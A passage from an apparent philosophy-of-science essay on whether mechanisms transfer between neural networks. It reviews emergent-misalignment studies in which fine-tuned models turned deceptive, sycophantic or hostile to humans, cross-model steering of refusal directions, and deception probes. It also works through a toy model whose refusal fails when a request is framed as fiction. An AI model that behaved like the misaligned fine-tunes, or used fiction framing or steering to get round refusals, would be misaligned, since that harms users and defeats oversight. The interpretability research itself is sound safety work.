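| Same ten neighbours | Median score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images |
| Same neighbours, as a fixed share of the set | Roughly stable |
| Same spanning tree (the shortest set of links that connects all inputs) | Some agreement, but about 88% of the shared links only joined nearest neighbours |
| CKA, best pair of layers, corrected for chance | Growth with model size lost or reversed in three model families, kept in one |
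| CKA at a fixed depth, corrected for chance | Growth kept in all four families |

The fall in the first row is at least partly an effect of scale, as in the example with the cars. An input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a set of 16,384 than in a set of 256, so the test becomes stricter as the set grows. Even so, scores between Pythia-410M models trained from different seeds hardly changed with the size of the set. Those models share fine structure that vision and language models do not share with each other.

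The third row considerably weakens the evidence for convergence beyond neighbours, which came from the spanning trees. The last two rows leave the question of global convergence open. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between model size and CKA changed from 0.68 to −0.85 after the correction, because the chance level grew faster than the score. That comparison includes only three sizes. In another family, normalizing the activations differently changed the correlation from 0.70 to −1.00. A trend that depends this much on how researchers prepare the data is weak support for premise 2.

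Shi and colleagues also tested whether the distances between inputs in vision and language models have the same order and differ only by stretching. After they accounted for a linear relation between the distances, a flexible stretch that preserved their order explained almost none of the remaining difference, so the models differ in which inputs they place closer together.

A low similarity score doesn't prove that two mechanisms differ. Suppose a network's output is 2·h₁ + 3·h₂. If we double h₁ and halve its weight, the output stays the same for every input. This is only a change of units, as trivial as a rotation, but it can change which states are nearest to each other. Before the change, the state (0, 0) is closer to (2, 0) than to (0, 3). Afterwards, (2, 0) has moved to (4, 0), so (0, 3) is closer.

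Training can remove such differences. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to reconstruct their inputs. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours at any sample size. With the penalty, they agreed reliably from 4,096 samples upwards. The task was the same in both cases, so the convergence came from the training method.

### Steering a large model with a small one

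Similarity scores say nothing about premise 3, because they don't involve any intervention. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, tested whether a direction that controls a small model's behaviour also controls a larger one. They used Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b, whose internal states have 2,304 and 3,584 coordinates. The main experiment had four steps:

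1. Run both models on the same general text, and fit an affine map from the small model's state h to the large model's state: A·h + p, where A is a matrix and p a fixed list of numbers.
2. Find a steering vector in the small model by subtracting its average state on one set of prompts from its average state on a contrasting set.
3. Use the map to convert the vector into the large model's coordinates.
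4. Add the converted vector to the large model's states, and compare the effect with that of a vector found in the large model directly.

The refusal experiment contrasted harmless prompts with harmful ones. The converted vector changed the large model's refusals about as much as the large model's own vector did, though each average covered only 15 responses. The two vectors also shifted the model's preferences similarly on most of the multiple-choice tasks tested.

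This is better evidence for a shared realizer than any similarity score, because it concerns what the direction does. One detail makes it harder to interpret. A steering vector is a difference between two states, so p should cancel out:

(A·h₁ + p) − (A·h₂ + p) = A·(h₁ − h₂)

Bello and colleagues nevertheless add p to the converted vector, so all converted vectors share a component, regardless of the behaviour they are meant to control. The two models also belong to the same family and tokenize text the same way. Bello and colleagues mention that a concurrent study by Oozeer and others had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

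### When the map makes the match

A flexible map between two models raises [the same problem](#) as one between a network and an algorithm. If a small model stores two words and a large model stores whether those words are synonyms, a map from the small model to the large one could do the comparison itself.

An affine map can't do much computation of this kind, but it can still fit by chance if it has enough coordinates. A second piece of evidence from Bello and colleagues shows how easily this happens. They took 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder for each model and fitted a linear map from one list of feature directions to the other. The remaining error was about 114, far lower than for random matrices, and they call this strong evidence that the two sets of features are linearly related.

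The number 114 is about what we would expect from unrelated features. Sparse autoencoders usually give each feature direction a length of 1, so the total size of the target list is √16,384 = 128. A least-squares fit with 3,584 free coordinates removes about 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the squared size of any unrelated target. This leaves an error of

128 · √(1 − 0.22) ≈ 113

The random matrices probably had larger errors because their entries were larger. Features in separately trained autoencoders also come in an arbitrary order, so there was little reason to expect the lists to match row by row. The steering results don't depend on this calculation.

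Untrained networks and new kinds of input are useful controls here too. Researchers can also fit the map on general text rather than on the prompts that define the steering vector, as Bello and colleagues did. They can also convert an unrelated direction and check that it does not have the same effect.

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) fitted maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. These maps reconstructed activations on new prompts better than maps that pair layers at the same relative depth. Each layer of one model corresponded to a band of neighbouring layers in the other, and matching it to only one layer made the results worse. Steering vectors and a detector for false statements also transferred between models.

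These maps mix layers differently for each prompt and then apply a small neural network. Their success shows that one model's states contain enough information to reconstruct much of another's, but it is weaker evidence that both models store that information in the same form. Sudakov and colleagues note that many maps are possible and that the most flexible are typically the hardest to interpret.

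### One mechanism in two architectures

Most of these comparisons are between transformers. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem in the field. Mamba is a useful contrast because it has no attention heads. It reads text in order and updates a fixed-size state, so it can't look back at earlier tokens directly.

*Towards Universality* (2024) compared how transformers and Mamba continue repeated patterns, which transformers do mainly with induction heads and the components they work with. It found that Mamba uses a similar mechanism, implemented slightly differently. Whether this is one realizer or two depends on how realizers are classified. The two architectures seem to take similar steps, as birds and mammals do in hearing, so they would count as one realizer if classified by steps but as two if classified by components, since they have none in common.

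Architecture can also affect the algorithm. A network that counts items could keep a running total, or it could store each item separately and add them up when it produces the answer. An interchange intervention distinguishes the two. If we replace the state at the third item with the state at the fifth item of another run, a network with a running total will reach 6 at the next item, while a network that adds up the items again will still reach 4.

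*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) used interchange interventions to compare transformers with both kinds of program. Transformers trained on variable-length sequences matched the program that uses separate input values more closely than the others did, so the paper suggests that the others may partly rely on positions. Even within one architecture, then, the version of the task can affect which program fits best.

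### Different uses and shared data

Two networks can arrange their inputs in the same way but use them differently. The Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition both start by placing numbers on circles, so comparing those circles alone could not tell the algorithms apart. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate the general point with Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a state responds to dogs, but also to a horse in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. Correlations with the input can't settle which it represents. Landau and Keren argue that we have to look at how later parts of the system use the state, which premise 3 also requires.

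Another, simpler explanation for much of the convergence is that the models learned from similar data. Shapiro objected that Bechtel and Mundale had compared only brains with a common ancestor. The same objection applies here, because models trained on the same internet text are not independent attempts at the same problem. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often want models to resemble people, and that they choose designs that suit the available hardware. The inputs used for the comparison also matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation is the joint product of a model and the data it receives, so the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain the whole similarity.

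If shared data explains the convergence, any bridge law would hold only for models trained on that kind of data, much as Kim's laws hold only for a particular species. Even that scope may be too broad. Shi and colleagues trained image networks on the same images with two objectives, both of which teach a network to recognize matching pairs. With 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of networks trained with different objectives failed the test for shared neighbours.

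## Emergent misalignment in separately fine-tuned models

If a finding about one model's mechanism carries over to any other model, it should carry over between two models fine-tuned from the same base model, because they differ only in their last stage of training. Emergent misalignment is a good test case because researchers have produced it many times from the same few base models and have looked for a common cause.

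### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of harmful example makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also answered harmless questions with illegal advice, praise of Nazi ideology and the view that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of GPT-4o's before fine-tuning.

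This effect did not appear when models were fine-tuned on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent the examples imply matters more than their content. Other researchers have since caused emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

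These fine-tunes seem to realize one higher-level state, misalignment. The question is whether it has the same realizer in each of them.

### Finding a direction and removing it

We can write a direction in activation space as a list of numbers, one for each activation in a layer, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Researchers find a candidate direction for misalignment the way they find a steering vector, by subtracting the model's average activations over aligned answers from its average activations over misaligned ones.

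Removing a direction v from a state h means subtracting the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)·v

Here h·v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in h and v. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then h·v is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The new state is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Later layers still receive everything else in the state.

If removing the direction reduces misbehaviour and the model still writes coherently, the misbehaviour depended on something along that direction. Researchers also need to remove a random direction, to check that the effect does not come merely from disturbing the model. Even then, the direction may not represent misalignment alone, because a difference between two averages includes whatever distinguishes the two sets of answers, such as their topic or format.

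### One direction for three kinds of bad advice

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues applied this method to versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fine-tuned on the medical, financial and sports datasets. According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the directions from different fine-tunes had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Each state in this model has 5,120 numbers, so two random directions would usually have a cosine similarity within 0.03 of zero.

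Soligo and colleagues removed one fine-tuned model's misalignment direction at every layer, which reduced the model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models fine-tuned on other data eliminated 90% of the misalignment in one case and 78% in another. This is much better evidence of a shared realizer than the similarity scores, because it shows that the direction has the same effect in several models.

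However, Nadaf points out that all these models were fine-tuned from one released model, so their agreement may not extend to other base models. Nadaf's experiments suggest that the fine-tunes inherited what they share. Nadaf had the unmodified Qwen model process the same answers twice, after one prompt that described the speaker as reckless and another that described the speaker as careful. The differences between the two sets of states gave a few directions for each of four subjects, including code, and these overlapped far more than random directions would.

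Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding these directions to the unmodified model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data. Nadaf cannot tell whether the model lost a mechanism for misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character at all.

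The timing also mattered, because when Nadaf removed the same directions from a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. Such findings therefore depend on the intervention as well as the direction. Nadaf cites a sharper contrast from Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who worked with other model sizes. Removing a similar direction during training reduced misalignment, but pushing the model away from that direction during training raised it from 24% to 51%.

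### When one of the models learned from code

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested how far the result of Soligo and colleagues extends. They noticed that the medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice, and added datasets in other formats. One contains unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some datasets as code without changing the content, so that the taste in music became a function that returns the name of a favourite kind of music. These are the average similarities between the directions they found:

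| Base model | Fine-tunes compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

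The directions for medical advice and musical taste are very similar, though the two topics have little in common except a conversational format. The direction for medical advice is much less similar to the direction for the same advice written as code. So the format of the training data affected the direction more than the content did.

Li and colleagues then tried to transfer an intervention between models. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.28%, more than triple the original rate.

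It is not obvious why the rate rose. Let m be the medical model's own direction and c the one from the code-trained model. Removing c from a state h changes its component along m to

h·m − (h·c)·(c·m)

On average, c·m is only −0.04, so this component grows by about 4% of h·c, which is small unless the state lies very far along c. The increase in misbehaviour probably came from removing something else along c that had been restraining it, or from a more general disturbance. Removing a random direction would help to decide between these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include that test and covers only one pair of models. The result clearly shows a failure of transfer, but it is only weak evidence that the two models have opposite mechanisms.

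Low cosine similarity between two directions also doesn't rule out a shared cause. Suppose training on medical advice moves a model's states by s + 3a and training on code moves them by s + 3b, where s, a and b are perpendicular and have length 1. The cosine similarity between the two changes is 1/10, because the parts they don't share are larger than the part they do. Removing the second direction from the first change would leave 90% of s.

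Differences in format could explain why Li and colleagues' results differ from Nadaf's, in which code shared most of its structure with the other subjects. Nadaf compared two readings of identical text, so differences in format cancelled out. Li and colleagues used averages over different answers, which can include these differences. But the two studies also used different base models, so this explanation needs a direct test.

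### Features that several fine-tunes share

There is some direct evidence that misalignment has a common cause in models fine-tuned on code and models fine-tuned on advice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They found a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. It became more active in every misaligned fine-tune they examined, and this increase perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tunes from the aligned ones. Pushing the original model towards this feature made it misaligned, and pushing misaligned fine-tunes away from it suppressed their misbehaviour.

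Other features differed with the training data. Training on obviously wrong advice strengthened features related to sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice strengthened one related to understatement. The code-trained model had the most distinctive pattern. Wang and colleagues also found some connection between these features and behaviour, since the models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers.

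The shared feature makes it unlikely that the fine-tunes of GPT-4o have completely different realizers of misalignment. But the feature belongs to a dictionary made for GPT-4o, so it can't be copied directly into an unrelated model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of search in four open-weight models and again found that fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and personas used in jailbreaks. Steering single features caused misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. In this case, the method of searching for the cause carried over to other models, which is useful even if every model needs its own search.

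### The same attention heads

Two models could share a direction but write to it with different components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the attention heads involved. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the medical, financial and sports datasets and found a misalignment direction for each model. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tune into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's state towards the fine-tune's direction at layer 23.

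Each fine-tune had 368 candidate heads. Three heads were among the top five in all three fine-tunes, two of them in layer 21 and one in layer 18. If the top fives were random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001.

Comparing heads by number makes sense here only because the fine-tunes inherited their heads from a common base.

To find out whether the heads matter, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads with the base model's outputs while the fine-tune wrote its answers. They compared this with ten random sets of heads from the same layers:

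| Training data | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads contribute to misalignment in all three models, but without them the medical model still gave more than half as many misaligned answers as it did with them.

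A second experiment tested whether the three shared heads have the same effect in each model. Haseeb and Tahir measured how strongly a model prefers a given misaligned answer to an aligned one. They inserted the heads' outputs from a donor model and calculated

recovery = (score with donor's heads − score with base model's heads) / (normal score − score with base model's heads)

A recovery of 1 means the donor's heads have the same effect as the model's own. For example, the financial model's average score was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the base model's heads, and −0.037 with the medical model's heads, which gives a recovery of 0.070/0.120, or 0.58. Averaged over individual prompts, the six possible transfers had recoveries between 0.59 and 1.19.

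This evidence compares what matched heads do as well as where they attend, which no evidence did for the models trained from different seeds. It is still limited. There were only nine prompts, and recoveries for single prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73. The answers used to find all three directions came from the medical model, which may have made the directions more alike. A head's output also depends on earlier layers, so the heads might only pass on a change that fine-tuning made elsewhere.

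Haseeb and Tahir's models were all trained on advice, a case in which Li and colleagues would also expect agreement. Repeating the transplants with a model trained on insecure code would be a much harder test.

### Similar rates, different misbehaviour

So far, "misaligned" has meant that a judge, usually another language model, gave an answer a low score for alignment. This score may be too coarse to identify one behaviour. The rate of misaligned answers also depends on the questions. Nadaf notes that the GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

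In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. Fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour often showed a very different mix of the eight kinds. They ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may come from the random seed. But Wang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in GPT-4o, where the code-trained model was more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, and the advice-trained models were more likely to give users harmful advice.

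Misbehaviour also depends on what the model is asked to do. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads fairly evenly across subjects but less evenly across tasks. When tutoring in any subject, models trained to be bad tutors misbehaved more than models trained to give bad critiques. Betley and colleagues similarly found that their code-trained models gave more misaligned answers when required to use a Python template.

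Li and colleagues could predict some of this before fine-tuning. They measured the distance between the base model's state for each test question and its average state for the training data. The smaller the distance, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. When they prompted models to act evil instead of fine-tuning them, this pattern disappeared or varied from model to model. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not simply the adoption of an evil persona.

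That conclusion counts against a persona that is equally active on all questions, but not against one that is more active on questions resembling the training data. The second kind would fit both the distances and the shared feature in GPT-4o. In either case, two fine-tuned models that misbehave at the same overall rate may do so on different questions and in different ways. They would then fail Polger and Shapiro's sameness condition, and differences between their mechanisms would not be a case of multiple realization.

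### Detectors in models they were not built for

A detector only has to recognize misconduct, so it could work in a new model even if an intervention would not. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested this on six models from four families using linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a model's activations. For each ordered pair of models, they fitted a rotation between the two on 600 neutral sentences, then used it to convert a probe from the first model for use in the second.

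They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Converted probes worked well when the correct label depended only on the prompt, as in detecting unsafe requests. On the main tasks of this kind, their advantage over guessing was 94% to 99.5% as large as that of a similar probe trained on the new model.

The probes did worse at predicting sycophancy, which Alpman and Altun defined as changing an answer to agree with the user. One type of probe fell from 0.82 in the model it was made for to 0.62 in others, and a simpler type fell from 0.78 to 0.71. This is partly because the models are often sycophantic on different prompts. Agreement between them was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a probe could identify the prompts on which one model is sycophantic and still be wrong about another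 model. But on the full set of prompts, most of the simpler probe's loss came from the converted direction working less well.

More flexible maps matched the neutral sentences more closely than the rotation did, but probes converted with them worked less well. A close overall match between two models therefore does not guarantee that a particular probe will transfer.

The results for deception look better, although most of the lies tested came from instructions to play a role. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe to distinguish lies from honest answers in one model family and tested it in two others. To avoid matching coordinates between models, Nyoma described each internal state by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs. The average score was 0.933, and it was still 0.821 when the method of eliciting lies also changed. However, the models were small, and the probe may partly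 have recognized role-play. Deception that nobody asked for matters more for safety, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites findings that different kinds of deception can have different internal representations.

Nyoma also tried to use the direction to change what a model wrote. Adding it to the states behind eight honest answers produced incoherent text instead of lies, and subtracting it from the states behind eight lies never produced the truth. So a direction can indicate deception without causing it. In Kim's terms, it doesn't fill the causal role, and its success in other models is little evidence about whether they share a realizer. This matters less to someone who only wants to detect deception, as long as the direction keeps working on new kinds of deception.

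### Carrying a finding over

Before researchers apply a finding to another model, they should check that the two models misbehave in the same ways and on the same kinds of questions. They also need a way to match the models' internal states. Researchers can often use the same coordinates for models fine-tuned from the same base model, but for unrelated models they need to fit a map between the internal states using neutral text.

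The remaining requirements depend on how researchers want to use the finding. A detector has to predict the new model's behaviour without too many false alarms, including on formats not used to build the detector. An intervention has to reduce misbehaviour more than a random direction does, and ideally about as much as a direction found in the new model. Li and colleagues' medical model shows why researchers have to test whether these requirements are met instead of inferring it from the shared base model.

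If a transfer fails, the reason could lie in the method, the mechanism or the behavioural category. Searching the second model for its own direction helps to separate these:

| Result in the second model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The copied direction fails, but works after a rotation | The models store the same thing in different coordinates |
| Only the model's own direction works, and it misbehaves in the same ways as the first model | One behaviour has two realizers |
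| Only the model's own direction works, and it misbehaves in different ways | The category covers more than one behaviour |
| Not even the model's own direction works | The mechanism may not lie along a single direction |

The difference between code-trained and advice-trained models fits the third row best. Their directions differ, and in GPT-4o they also tend to misbehave in different ways. "Emergent misalignment" may therefore be a mixed category, a little like jade, and a finding about one part of it would not generalize to the rest. The comparison is inexact because the GPT-4o fine-tunes also share a feature that influences misbehaviour in all of them. A detector based on that feature could work across the category, but a repair based on the average difference between good and bad answers might work only for fine-tunes with similar training data.

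## Whether a variable with many realizers is one kind, and what this does to explanation

Emergent misalignment may be a mixed category, which would help explain why its directions often fail to transfer between fine-tunes. To decide whether it is mixed, we need a test for whether a category is a single kind. Philosophers have proposed several tests, which can give different results. We can compare them on an invented model whose workings we know completely.

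The model refuses dangerous requests. Neuron a has an activation of 2 for dangerous requests about chemistry, and neuron b has an activation of 2 for dangerous requests about breaking into computers. Otherwise their activations are 0. Researchers define a high-level variable, "dangerous", which is true when a + b is at least 2. Its two realizers are (2, 0) and (0, 2), though a request about breaking into a chemical plant's computers produces both at once, (2, 2). A third neuron, f, has an activation of 1.5 if the request is presented as fiction and 0 if it is not. The model then computes

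refusal score = max(0, a − f) + b

and refuses if the score is at least 1. For an ordinary request, both realizers give a score of 2. If the request is presented as fiction, (0, 2) still gives 2, but (2, 0) gives only 0.5 and the model complies.

### How well one realizer predicts the other

Kim's reason for denying that jade is a kind was that findings about jadeite tell us nothing about nephrite. To apply his test of projectibility here, suppose researchers look for ways to stop the model from refusing. They try 100 changes to the layers that use the refusal score and 100 ways of rewording the request:

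| Changes tried | Stop chemistry refusals | Stop computer refusals | Stop both | Share of chemistry findings that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 changes to later layers | 20 | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 100 rewordings | 20 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All 200 | 40 | 40 | 22 | 55% |

Before any tests on chemistry, each change has a 20% chance of stopping computer refusals. If a change to the later layers stops chemistry refusals, its chance of stopping computer refusals rises to 90%. A rewording that stops chemistry refusals still has a 20% chance, so its success on chemistry is no evidence about computer refusals. "Dangerous" is therefore projectible for changes to later layers but not for rewordings, where it is like jade. This fits Block's view that whether something is a kind depends on what we want to project.

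The combined figure of 55% is misleading because it depends on how many changes of each sort the researchers happened to try. A single transfer rate for a variable has the same problem unless we know which findings it covers.

Projectibility is what we care about in practice, but it is an awkward test. The researchers had to test both realizers to fill in the table, and by then they no longer needed to project from one to the other. We want a reason, before checking, to expect that a finding about one realizer will carry over to the other.

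### Clusters of properties and a common cause

Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, offered such a reason in papers from the late 1980s and 1990s. He held that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property has to be present in every member. Tigers usually have orange fur, stripes and four legs, but a white tiger or one with three legs is still a tiger. Common descent and interbreeding keep tigers alike, so we can learn about tigers in general by studying a few of them.

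In a neural network, the mechanism might be training. Suppose developers trained the model on both sorts of dangerous request and rewarded the same style of answer to each: a refusal, a short apology and an offer of safer help. Both realizers would then lead to this cluster of behaviours, even if one occasionally produced no apology. We could expect findings about the shared style to carry over from one realizer to the other, but not findings about the wording of requests, if the model learned to recognize the two subjects from different examples.

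Training causes nearly everything in a network, so if any effect of training counted as a kind, nearly every variable would be one. We have to identify the part of training that made these properties go together. To do this, researchers could retrain the model without examples of refusing computer requests. If it still refused those requests in the usual style, training on chemistry refusals would be enough to produce the whole cluster. If it complied, the two realizers' similar effects would probably come from separate parts of training.

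Another difficulty is that training stops, unlike the interbreeding that keeps tigers alike. The cluster stays together while the weights are fixed, but if later training on chemistry alone breaks it up, nothing restores it. By Boyd's test, "dangerous" may therefore be a kind in the original model but not in its fine-tuned versions.

### A property that later layers use

We can also look inside the network for a lower-level property that the realizers share and that the rest of the computation depends on. Here that property is a + b = 2, much like the shared sum in the equality network. For ordinary requests, the refusal score is a + b, so later steps don't depend on which neuron was active. This explains why, in the table, changes to later layers usually affect both subjects, because they act after the two signals have merged, while a rewording can keep one neuron from responding without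 affecting the other.

This test gives us reason to expect, before we have tried transfer, that it will succeed in some cases and fail in others. If the request is presented as fiction, the score depends on more than the sum, because f reduces the contribution of a but not of b. "Dangerous" then fails the test, although Boyd could treat the fiction case as an exception within a cluster.

The test would be too strict outside neural networks. Different forms of money share no such physical property, but economists can still project from one to another. The test also doesn't show whether a second model uses a similar sum. But where researchers can read the weights, it would be odd to ignore them and rely only on a transfer rate.

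Medical researchers look for a similar point of convergence. Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, gives the example of retinitis pigmentosa, an eye disease that any of 75 to 300 gene mutations can cause. The mutations don't seem to realize any one higher-level cause, but they all lead to the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina. Biologists call such a shared step a final common pathway, and according to Ross, they often doubt that a proposed disease is legitimate if its cases share no causal process.

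So a and b may be two separate causes that both affect the refusal score, rather than two realizers of one cause. To decide, we need to know when it is right to combine several causes into one variable.

### Only as much detail as the effect needs

Combining causes leaves out the differences between them, and philosophers have long argued about when an explanation may do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1984 example from Zenon Pylyshyn. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, hurries to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. We can predict the second 1 from what the pedestrian saw and knows about emergency numbers. Pylyshyn argued that a description of nerve signals and muscle contractions would miss this generalization, because people can learn the number, notice an accident and dial in countless physical ways.

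Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should include enough detail to bring about its effect and no more, a rule he called proportionality. *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* states the rule in terms of screening off. One state screens off another from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had the first state occurred without the second. A proportional cause screens off every more specific version of itself, and no less specific version screens it off. In Yablo's example, a pigeon pecks at anything red, so redness screens off scarlet, which is too specific. "Coloured" is too general, because the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a blue target.

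By this rule, "dangerous" is a better explanation of an ordinary refusal than (2, 0), because the model would also have refused if the state had been (0, 2). But "dangerous" can't explain why the model complies with a chemistry request presented as fiction, because it would have refused if the state had been (0, 2).

Yablo compares a state only with more or less specific versions of itself. Bertrand Russell had argued that if a cause must also screen off all later events, no cause can come before its effect. In a network, the final layer would screen off every earlier layer, so nothing before it could cause the output. Yablo calls this excessive demand superproportionality, and uses a rough calculation to show how rarely candidates would meet it. Suppose each of two candidate causes has an even chance of screening off the other. A candidate qualifies only if it screens off its rival and is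 not screened off in return, which has a probability of 1/4. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that neither qualifies is (3/4)², or 56%. With five candidates, the chance that none qualifies is 98%.

### Which variables to combine

Proportionality depends on which variables we compare. Woodward's *Explanatory autonomy* (2018) discusses two objections from Franklin-Hall's *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’* (2016). One uses a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the variable seems to fit the effect perfectly, but it omits every other colour.

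Woodward concludes that we should prefer explanations that show more fully how the effect depends on its causes. On this view, "the scarlet colour caused the pecking" is true but incomplete as an explanation. The standard applies to explanations that someone can produce, and they can meet it to different degrees.

Franklin-Hall also objects that this kind of standard rewards lumping causes together. Suppose the pigeon also pecks if someone tickles its chin or stimulates its brain. "A red target, tickling or stimulation" covers more cases than "a red target", but seems a worse explanation because it gives less information about what happened.

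Woodward replies that these three causes are separate variables rather than values of one variable. A cannonball can't have a mass of 10 kilograms and 20 kilograms at once, so those masses are values of one variable. But a pigeon can see a red target while someone tickles it. If we combine the three causes into one variable, we can no longer say that a blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to red but not to tickling.

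By this standard, a and b are separate variables too, because (2, 2) is possible and we can disable either neuron alone. "Dangerous" then summarizes two causes, and we may use it when the differences between them don't affect what we want to explain. This seems to describe many network variables better than treating each as one state with alternative realizers. It also fits the neuron groups that can each switch an answer within one language model.

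### When further detail makes no difference

Woodward uses the term conditional irrelevance for the situation in which we may use such a summary. Let X be the higher-level variables, Y the lower-level ones and E the effect. Y is irrelevant to E, conditional on X, if

- changing X by an intervention can change E,
- changing Y by an intervention can change E, and
- once an intervention has fixed X, no further change to Y that is compatible with X changes E.

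Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, expresses a similar idea in probabilities. If A is the higher-level effect, B the higher-level cause and b its realizer, then

P(A | b) > P(A), but P(A | B and b) = P(A | B)

Suppose the model receives 1,000 ordinary requests: 100 dangerous chemistry requests, 100 dangerous computer requests and 800 harmless ones. It refuses 20% of all requests and 100% of those with the state (2, 0), so the realizer is relevant to refusal. But it refuses 100% of all dangerous requests, so once we know that a request is dangerous, knowing the realizer doesn't help us predict refusal. If every request is presented as fiction, the model refuses 50% of the dangerous ones but none of those with the state (2, 0), so the equality fails.

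Irrelevance always concerns a particular effect. Here are the refusal scores for four effects that a researcher might want to explain:

| Effect to explain | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | Does the realizer matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to an ordinary request | 2, refuses | 2, refuses | 4, refuses | No |
| Answer to a request presented as fiction | 0.5, complies | 2, refuses | 2.5, refuses | Yes |
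| Ordinary answer after further training reduces a's weight from 1 to 0.4 | 0.8, complies | 2, refuses | 2.8, refuses | Yes |
| Ordinary answer after further training raises the threshold from 1 to 5 | 2, complies | 2, complies | 4, complies | No |

Further training doesn't always make the realizer matter. With a threshold of 5, the model complies in all three states. But with a threshold of 3, it would refuse only in the state (2, 2), so the realizer would matter.

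The irrelevance in the first row also applies only to whether the model refuses. The scores differ, since (2, 2) gives 4 instead of 2, so explaining how firmly the model refuses would require more detail than "dangerous" provides.

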